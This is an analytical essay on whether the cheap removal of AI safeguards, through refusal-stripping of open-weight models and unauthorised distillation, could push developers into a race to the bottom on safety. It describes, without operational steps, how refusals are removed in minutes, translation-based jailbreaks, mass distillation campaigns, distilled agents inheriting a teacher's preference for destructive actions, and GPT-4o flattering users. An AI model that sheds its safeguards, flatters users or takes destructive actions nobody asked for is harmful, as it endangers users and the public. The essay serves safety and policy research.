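# Removable safeguards and the race to the bottom in AI safety

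## How safeguards are lost downstream, and why that might start a race to the bottom

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from causing harm. Companies that train large models use several kinds at once. They teach a model to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons, screen its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Some also keep dangerous material out of the model's training text. These safeguards cost money, and some irritate customers whose requests were harmless.

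Many of these safeguards can be removed. Someone who has a copy of a model, or who trains another model on its answers, can end up with much of the original's ability and few of its safeguards. The obvious worry is misuse, but there is also an economic one. If customers switch to the versions with fewer safeguards, the company that paid to develop the safeguards earns less from them and may spend less on safety next time. Its competitors may do the same, which would be a race to the bottom in safety. Judging how likely this is requires defining some terms and separating several claims that people tend to conflate.

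The developer is the company that trains the original model and decides how much to spend on its safety. A downstream actor is anyone who adapts, copies, hosts or sells access to the model after its release. The deployer is whoever offers a model to users, and may be the developer or a downstream actor.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Training gradually adjusts these weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

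Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, arranges the options on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next options are hosted access, through an application such as a chatbot, and access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let API customers adapt the model. In all these arrangements, nobody outside the developer gets the weights, and the model counts as closed. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but this is a loose use of the term because most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

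Open-weight models are current enough to compete with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the gap in cyber capabilities is four to seven months. He also points out that most of the capable open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, are Chinese, so a company may lose customers to a developer under a different government.

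Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Downstream actors mostly do this for harmless reasons, such as wanting a model that drafts legal documents, takes medical notes or handles a language the developer neglected. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals, so it can weaken those refusals even when the person doing it doesn't intend to.

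Safeguards can also be lost through distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, describes distillation as training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student learns to replicate the teacher's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheaper versions of large, expensive ones. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it, and the Forum calls this "adversarial" distillation. The distiller needs enough of the teacher's outputs and enough computing power, but not the teacher's weights, so keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent others from copying its abilities.

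A modified or distilled model that keeps much of the original's capability but lacks its safeguards is a stripped copy.

### Where the safeguards sit

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) sorts technical safeguards by the stage of a model's life at which they apply, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The physical location of each safeguard determines whether a downstream actor ends up with it.

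A developer can add safeguards in four ways. It can leave material such as detailed virology out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. It can train the model to refuse requests that it has the knowledge to answer. It can place filters around the model, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block the bad ones. It can also monitor and control use through usage records, identity checks, terms of service and the power to close an account or withdraw a model.

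| Safeguard | After downloading the weights | After distilling the model | When only renting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The gap in knowledge comes with the weights and is costly to fill | The teacher cannot pass on what it never learned, but the student may have learned it elsewhere | In force |
| Trained behaviour | Present at first; further training can undo it | Carries over in part or not at all | In force, though some prompts get round it |
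| Filters | Absent unless the downstream actor chooses to run them | Absent from the student; they screen the teacher's answers only while the distiller collects them | In force; the host runs them |
| Monitoring and use rules | Licence terms remain on paper; the developer sees nothing | The developer may notice the collecting, but not the later use | In force |

Users rent access to a closed model from a host, which can watch for misuse and ban accounts, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. But Bengio and colleagues report that people who set out to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undermined models through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. The host can still respond when problems appear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o,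 then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month. No one can take back those copies, and although a hosting platform can stop many casual users by delisting a model, motivated users will find a copy elsewhere.

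Filters and monitoring are not part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. A developer may publish a filter alongside its model, and a conscientious deployer may run it, but anyone else can leave it off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring how dangerous open-weight models become without their safeguards, starts from the fact that controls on inputs and outputs cannot be enforced on a user who has the weights.

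Downloaded models come trained to refuse some requests, and removing those refusals has become common. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the hosting platform Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models that people have altered in one particular way so that they stop refusing, up from about 600 in 2024. Many of these listings will be near-duplicates or toys, and the count doesn't show how many people use the models or for what.

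Safeguards made by leaving material out of the training data last longest. Casper and colleagues judge from the studies so far that leaving out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering for general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, does not. Results are mixed even for leaving out whole fields, since one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. They also warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The difference between removable and durable safeguards is therefore how many resources it takes to undo them. A removable safeguard is one that a downstream actor can remove with few resources and without much loss of capability. A durable safeguard stays effective, or takes substantial resources to undo, after someone has copied or modified the model.

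A distilled model is a different case because the student is a separate model that inherits only what the teacher's answers teach it. In *DART* (2026), a study of training models to treat demographic differences sensibly, the student picked up the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's outputs safe. The researchers suspect that distillation passes on explicit task knowledge but not implicit limits on behaviour. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling on harmless tasks can also erode refusals the student already had, so a developer can weaken a model's safeguards without intending to.

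### What counts as a race to the bottom

A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers a standard because others have, until all end lower than they would jointly choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, choose safety budgets *a* and *b*. This is a race to the bottom if two conditions hold. First, the budget that is best for A must fall when *b* falls, and the budget that is best for B must fall when *a* falls, so that each cut provokes another. Second, both developers must end up worse off, by their own reckoning, than they would be at some higher pair of budgets. If no cut provokes another, the developers may underspend on safety, but they aren't racing. If neither regrets the outcome, they have followed each other down to a level that suits them both, though it may still be bad for everyone else.

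*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, is the standard treatment of the problem in AI. It describes responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, yet each believes it gains by being less careful. The paper's definition is deliberately looser than that of some theorists, who require that a company benefit from carelessness whatever the others do. It requires only that the company benefit given what it expects the others to do.

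In their account, the pressure comes from competition on speed. Safety work takes time and money, since it involves testing, research, and delaying or abandoning some products. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its safety work to go faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth the effort, even counting all the advantages of being first. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) briefly give the same account in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, and trace the pressure to trade-offs between safety and performance. Where caution makes a product worse, some company will be tempted to drop it, and that may be enough to make others do the same.

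Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings a great advantage in AI, but they acknowledge that it may not, since latecomers often do well in other industries. Without that advantage, companies would have much less reason to race. They call their paper an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also point out that a collective action problem among companies can be good for the public, as when a price war benefits customers. A race to the bottom on safety is more like pollution, which harms the public, because some of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people who neither made it nor bought it.

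In a race to the bottom, companies that all spend money on safety are tempted to spend less. Copies of models with their safeguards removed introduce a different kind of competitor. Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals never paid to develop them, so they have no safety spending to cut. They offer customers a permissive model at a low price, and only the developers can race by cutting spending on safety. This makes it easy to mistake three other problems for a race to the bottom.

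Free riding is using someone else's investment without paying for it. For example, a start-up might distil a rival's coding model, take care to keep it as cautious as the original, and sell it at half the price. Safety standards have not fallen, but the rival has lost part of the return on its whole investment, including capability, and may spend less on everything. That could eventually hurt safety, but the remedy is to protect the investment, because a safety rule would not address the free riding.

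In some markets, buyers cannot see quality. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot inspect. A bank choosing between two customer-service models may be unable to tell which will someday reveal a client's account details. It will not pay extra for the safer one, so the seller cannot recover the cost of making it safer. A monopolist would have the same reason to skimp, so the problem does not depend on competition. Buyers of copies with the safeguards removed are in nearly the opposite position, because they can see that the model no longer refuses requests, and that may be why they chose it.

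A single reckless actor may be enough to cause harm without a race to the bottom. If one gang commits fraud using a copy of a model stripped of its safeguards, people lose money even if no developer cuts its safety budget. The danger in this case depends on the least safe model in circulation, and economists call this kind of situation a weakest-link problem.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that removable safeguards start a race to the bottom comes apart into five premises:

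1. Copies keep most of the original's capability and lose its safeguards cheaply.
2. Enough customers choose these copies because they are more permissive.
3. This lowers the developer's return on safety.
4. Developers respond by spending less on safety.
5. The public is less safe as a result.

Each premise builds on the one before it, so the argument holds only if all of them are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given those before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that all of them are true would be about one in three. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. For each premise, there is also a realistic case in which it is false and the race does not start.

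If a developer keeps dangerous biology out of its training data, a downstream actor who downloads the model and removes its refusals gets a model that is willing to answer questions about pathogens but can't. Customers who want those answers have no reason to switch to it, so Premise 1 fails and the later steps in the chain don't follow. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may impair some beneficial uses. The premise can also fail because the person copying the model wants the copy to be safe. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a teacher that had been cautious since its earliest training kept their safety under later fine-tuning better than models given ordinary safety training at the end. The advantage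 disappeared when the later fine-tuning was heavily harmful, so this approach helps when distillers are careful and users are careless, but does little against hostile users.

The word "because" in premise 2 matters, since losing customers gives a developer a reason to weaken its safeguards only if the customers left because of them. A hospital may run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. The developer of a closed model would not win that hospital back by refusing less. The same can be true of customers who leave for a lower price. The number of people who switch because of safeguards also matters. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. A downstream actor can remove them on users' behalf, but someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from a model that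 will also discuss explosives. If the people who do switch are mostly those whose accounts the developer would have closed anyway, it has lost almost no legitimate business. Those people may do terrible damage with the models they switch to, which would be a grave misuse problem but would not start a race.

Premise 3 is about the return on safety, which is the extra profit a developer makes by spending more on safety, not about revenue. Revenue falls if customers leave because they never valued the safeguards, and they would not come back for a slightly looser model when a wholly unrestricted one is free. But the customers who remain care about caution, so another dollar spent on it earns roughly what it did before. The return falls chiefly where the developer could have kept the departing customers by relaxing its safeguards.

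Medicines show that safety can remain profitable despite fierce competition. Drug companies gain a good deal by reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom. They think the most likely answer is that regulation, liability and the market together make a company bear much of the cost of its own failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. A minimum imposed by a rule is called a safety floor. In AI, customers could also give providers a reason to invest in safety. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms build products on a provider's AI model and spend their own money to make it safer. The more the provider has already spent on safety, the less these firms need to add, so the provider can charge them for that safety. This incentive disappears when a customer loses nothing if the model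 fails, as is the case for most people running a stripped copy at home.

Even if the return on safety falls, a developer may choose not to cut safety, which would make premise 4 false. The law may forbid the cut, or the people who run the company may not want it. Askell and colleagues assume profit-seeking companies in order to study a bad case, but say they do not find the assumption plausible. The cut may also save too little to be worth making. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally able unsafe one. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers who face almost no safety tax keep safety high even when their rivals are close behind. The paper considers a substantial tax more likely, and in that case close rivals do reduce safety. The evidence from language models is mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite one training method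 that improved both harmlessness and helpfulness over the usual approach, but also arguments that safety will require real sacrifices of performance.

In the remaining case, developers do spend less but the public is no worse off. This can happen because not every safeguard protects people. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for defensive work when closed models refused to help. If the closed models' developers had dropped those refusals, they would have spent less on safety, and a company trying to defend itself would have had better tools. A developer might also give up on refusals that anyone can strip and spend a smaller sum on filtering its training data, which is harder to reverse. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of protection, and premise 5 holds only if the cuts fall on measures that were doing some good.

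## What a copied model keeps: capability and safeguards

Premise 1 is that copies keep most of the original's capability and lose its safeguards cheaply. A modified open-weight model keeps its capability almost automatically, because the downstream actor starts from the original's own weights. The points to check are how much it costs to remove the refusals and whether removing them damages anything else. A distiller starts from a different model and has to teach it, so it is uncertain how much capability the student model gains and what happens to the safeguards.

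### How cheap removal has become

Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR, in a story that WXXI News republished, that removing a model's refusals was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz sells security, so he has some reason to stress the danger, but in May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' version of the story, reports that the altered model answered questions about a poison that the original refused to discuss. The maker of one removal tool told the journalists that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

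The same toolmaker claims that people have used his software to produce more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that those models have been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times. The count of more than 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face is more reliable, but it covers only one technique. Research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, found that models altered with this technique outnumber those altered by other methods, according to WXXI News. If so, the platform's total is probably between 6,000 and 12,000.

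The cost of removing safeguards rises with the size of the model. FAR.AI, the research organisation that built *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, used a machine with eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. Its software could remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the researchers had to write separate code for a model of 405 billion. This work isn't practical on a $400 laptop, but once one person has done it, they can publish the result for everyone else to download or host.

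### The safety gap

A cheap removal would matter less if it also made the model stupid. To find out, FAR.AI defined the "safety gap", which compares how dangerous a model is before and after someone removes its safeguards. Danger here has two ingredients. A model has to know the answer to a dangerous question, and it has to be willing to give it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures the two separately and multiplies them:

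effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

Accuracy is the model's score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge that a weapon-maker or hacker would need, but they are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to fulfil. FAR.AI wrote 1,111 such requests with the help of another model and had an AI judge decide whether each reply was a refusal.

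The researchers tested ten models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 500 million to 405 billion parameters. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology when their safeguards were in place, and with as many as 95% when the safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which depended on model size and rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

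Arithmetic with these figures shows why the gap widens with scale. If removal raises compliance from 5% to 95%, the effective dangerous capability of a small model with 55% accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.49. For a large model with 85% accuracy, the same change raises it from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. Refusals hide almost all of the larger model's extra knowledge, and removal exposes it. A developer that tests only the version it plans to release will therefore see about the same low level of danger at every size.

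Removing safeguards sometimes made the models less capable. One method lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Another left answer quality about the same, so a downstream actor who chooses the right method gives up very little capability.

These results are good evidence for premise 1 as it applies to ordinary open-weight models, but the numbers are rough. Random guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right, so an accuracy of 55% overstates what the smallest model knows. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as competent at dangerous tasks as at the harmless questions used in their place, and the researchers warn that it may not be. They tested two older model families whose safeguards consisted of standard safety training. A model that never learned the dangerous material would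 have low accuracy before and after, so its gap would be small.

### What distillation passes on

A student model learns from the teacher's answers, which may contain no refusals. Someone who wants a good coding model collects answers to coding questions, which the teacher rarely has cause to refuse. The student then learns to code without learning when to refuse. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that models built by unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" the company's safeguards, but it does not test this prediction.

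Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more definite, stating that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models. It adds that, in the company's own research, distilling a leading model gave the student dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over between fields. If so, a teacher could refuse every question about pathogens and still make its students better at answering them. But Anthropic gives no figures for this research, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is. The DART experiment provides similar evidence on a much smaller scale, as its student picked up the teacher's reasoning without its restraint.

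Even if none of the teacher's safeguards transfer, the student keeps whatever safety training its own developer gives it. That developer can also use the teacher to build restrictions it wants for its own reasons. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Claude write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

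Training a model to copy another model's refusals can make it less safe. Safety training concentrates on English, and people can often get round a model's refusals by translating a harmful request into a less common language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by copying the refusals of a more robust model. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller open-weight models on its replies. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these. All three students gave unsafe answers more often than they had before the training, and they also got worse at school mathematics.

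| Student model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Maths score before | Maths score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

The rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The rise for Llama was small enough to be due to chance, although Llama gave fewer safe answers and more that the judge could not classify. Larger models from the same makers also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

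Zhang and colleagues suggest several causes. One is that training on a narrow task erodes what a model already knew, including its original refusals, which would also explain the mathematics results. Another is the style of the teacher's replies. Only 57% were plain refusals. About a third discussed the sensitive subject carefully while withholding the harmful part, and a small student seems to have learned from these that it could discuss the subject. When the researchers removed such replies from the training data, the damage shrank, and two of the three students ended up safer than they began. Copying refusals is therefore possible, but it takes deliberate effort, and a company that wants only Claude's coding ability has little reason to make that effort.

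The teacher's faults can also reach the student without anybody noticing. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. They trained a teacher to favour destructive actions, such as deleting an account when suspending it would be enough. They had the teacher write 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or producing reports, and removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They then trained a student only on the remaining plans, which contained no destructive actions.

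The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which deletion was possible but nobody had asked for it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before distillation. Some of this increase came from the format of the training data. The teacher's plans were short and decisive, and a student that learns to act immediately will sometimes delete things. A student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, the agents could investigate a problem before acting, and their actions had real effects inside a simulated system. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the model before distillation and 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher.

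The 35.5% figure is the average of three runs of the same training, which gave 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. Dang and colleagues report that their first, smaller evaluation had shown larger effects. They could not identify how the habit passes from teacher to student. An AI auditor read all 1,200 plans that passed the filter in the three runs and found one to remove, but the student trained without it was no safer. The plans that passed were milder than the reversible teacher's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. The filter itself may have passed on the habit, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans in the three runs and so changed which jobs the student learned about.

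Companies that distil a rival's model usually train a student from a different family, and the effect was weaker in that case. A Qwen student taught by a Llama teacher went from 16.2% to 25.5%, and in one of its three runs it ended up less destructive than it started. The students also mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. The experiment matters to premise 1 mainly because it shows that even careful distillers cannot confirm that a copy is safe by reading its training data.

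A possible reason why a bad habit survives distillation when refusals do not is that models refuse only when someone asks for something dangerous, whereas a tendency towards drastic action can affect everything they write. Consistent with this, when Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a particular phrase, its students inherited none of the behaviour. However, the teacher had also learned the habit less firmly, which could explain the result instead.

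### The campaigns against Claude

All of these experiments used small models. The distillation that could affect competition is much larger, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic's September account named seven laboratories and gave much higher figures.

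| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a service reselling access to American models |
| Zhipu (GLM) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
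| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No count; bought transcripts from resellers |

The growth between the columns is hard to interpret because some of it may come from better detection, and not every exchange is a piece of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Moonshot kept at least some of the replies for training, but the customers who received them were using Claude itself, with Claude's safeguards. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

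Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and holds the usage records behind its accusations, but others have made similar claims. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was "strong evidence" of the practice.

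Chinese commentators have mostly attacked the motive for the complaint. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the June accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Neither point is evidence about whether the exchanges took place.

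The exchanges quite possibly took place but made little difference. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert worked through the February figures and dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write), which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data would go. Yet he did not think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' success. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. The best models also now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts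 tasks and improves from its own successes and failures. A company has to generate those attempts with its own model, and they account for most of the computing.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, similarly concluded that a distiller can speed up or skip some phases of development, chiefly producing training data, but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason that Chinese companies keep up, and named their researchers' skill among the other reasons.

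Both judgements were made before Anthropic published its larger figures. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic also says that in its own tests distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because a few billion well-chosen tokens could greatly improve a model's tool use without explaining how its maker had a strong model to begin with. The sceptics' point matters more for premise 1, because it means that a distilled model is only partly a copy. A good share of its capability is its developer's own work and would exist even if nobody had distilled Claude.

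### The dispute over Kimi K3

This disagreement became a diplomatic matter in July 2026. In the middle of the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which commentators called the largest open-weight model in the world. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post. Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Kratsios distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he said "plays a vital role" in open innovation, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

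Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, since by his dates Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who complained that the US government had offered no evidence, and others who credited K3's technical innovations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries distil all the time.

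Xian's objection works well against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, because nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks. It is weaker against the idea that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers near the end of training, since developers usually add distilled data then, after the long and expensive part. Only Moonshot could say whether two weeks would have been enough for that.

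The objection also does not apply to distillation from Anthropic's older models, and on this point Anthropic's account differs from the White House's. Anthropic describes a large campaign by Moonshot, but says that the vast majority of the requests it traced in the customer-forwarding scheme went to Opus, an earlier line of models. The only laboratory it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which tried to extract the model's hacking skill. Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker. The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much better than the evidence that it distilled Fable.

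Zhipu's failure also qualifies Anthropic's warning that dangerous abilities carry over through general reasoning. If general reasoning were enough, Zhipu would hardly have needed to collect hacking exercises specifically. A teacher model's filters seem to limit what a distiller can take directly, even though the student model will not inherit those filters.

### How far behind, and at what price

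Customers can leave a closed model for an open-weight one only if the open-weight model is good enough. Open-weight models are probably less than a year behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. According to the Irish Times, open models have historically taken six to twelve months to catch up.

The lag varies widely around its average, depending on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which is building the visible parts of websites and applications. K3 also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader ranking of text models. A customer who wants web pages may therefore face no lag. There may still be one in finding software flaws. The NPR story on WXXI News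 cites security researchers who thought in May that defenders with the best closed models might still have an advantage over attackers with open ones. Benchmark scores may also understate the lag. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Chinese laboratories, because they need the publicity, approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look a little closer to the leaders than they are.

Axios reports that K3 costs roughly 40% less than its American rivals. Fable, at the top of the market, costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune figures that Exame repeats. Those who download an open-weight model pay the developer nothing per use, but they need hardware or a host to run it, which is expensive for the largest models.

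Switching from Claude to K3 saves money, but almost none of this saving comes from removing safeguards. A copy of K3 with its refusals removed would cost about as much to run as the original, since both are the same size and do the same amount of computing.

### Stripped copies and rivals that never had safeguards

A capable open-weight model might help with a cyberattack because someone removed its refusals, or because its developer did little safety training before releasing it. The user gets the same help either way, but only a model whose refusals were removed is a stripped copy and evidence for premise 1.

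A model that has lost its safeguards is easy to tell apart from one that never had them if testers have access to the model as its developer released it. They can put the same dangerous requests to the released version and to a version without refusals, as FAR.AI did. A model that once had working safeguards will refuse in the first test and comply in the second, while a model that never had them will comply in both and have a safety gap close to zero. A small gap is therefore not reassuring by itself, since it can mean either that the model lacks dangerous knowledge or that the released version already shares all it has. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 leaned towards the second case in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*'s results, since even the version Meta released complied with dangerous requests far more often than related models did.

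Outsiders often have to run such tests themselves because developers publish so little. When FAR.AI looked in mid-2025, DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for any of its models, and Alibaba had reported a brief one for Qwen 2.5 that covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Without published evaluations, nobody can assume that a model refused harmful requests before its safeguards were removed, although the lack of evaluations does not prove that the model is unsafe.

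People who want fewer refusals already exploit the differences between ordinary models. Anthropic describes a platform serving virologists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's operators used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so they did not need to modify or distil anything.

A distilled model can fall between a stripped copy and a model built independently. If a company distils some of its model's coding ability from Claude and does little safety training, the model has some of Claude's capability and none of its caution, so in that respect it resembles a stripped copy. But the company could have added refusals and chose not to, and it would have had the same choice with a model built entirely from its own data. Anthropic could prevent some of the copying by making Claude harder to distil. The company's model would then be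 somewhat weaker, but the company could still sell it without safeguards.

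## When customers choose the more permissive deployer

Premise 2 is that enough customers choose copies because the copies are more permissive. A deployer is more permissive than its rivals if its model refuses less and its use rules are looser. It may offer a copy with its safeguards removed, an open-weight model that never refused much, or a closed model with relaxed rules. Many permissive models are also cheap, so testing the premise requires separating customers who leave over safeguards from those who leave over price.

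### The condition for switching

A customer weighs what each model is worth to them against what it costs, and takes the copy when:

price gap + friction > capability gap + legal and trust costs

The price gap is how much less the copy costs than the original, and the capability gap is how much less useful it is. Friction is the trouble the original's safeguards cause the customer, from refused requests to hours spent rewording harmless ones. It depends on how often the model refuses and how much each refusal disrupts the customer's work. The copy has legal and trust drawbacks. A company that runs one may need a lawyer to read the licence, has no supplier to call when the model fails, and cannot be sure what else changed when somebody removed the refusals.

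Permissiveness decides the customer's choice only if the inequality holds with the friction and fails without it. If it holds in both cases, the customer would leave even without the friction, and if it fails in both, the customer stays despite the refusals.

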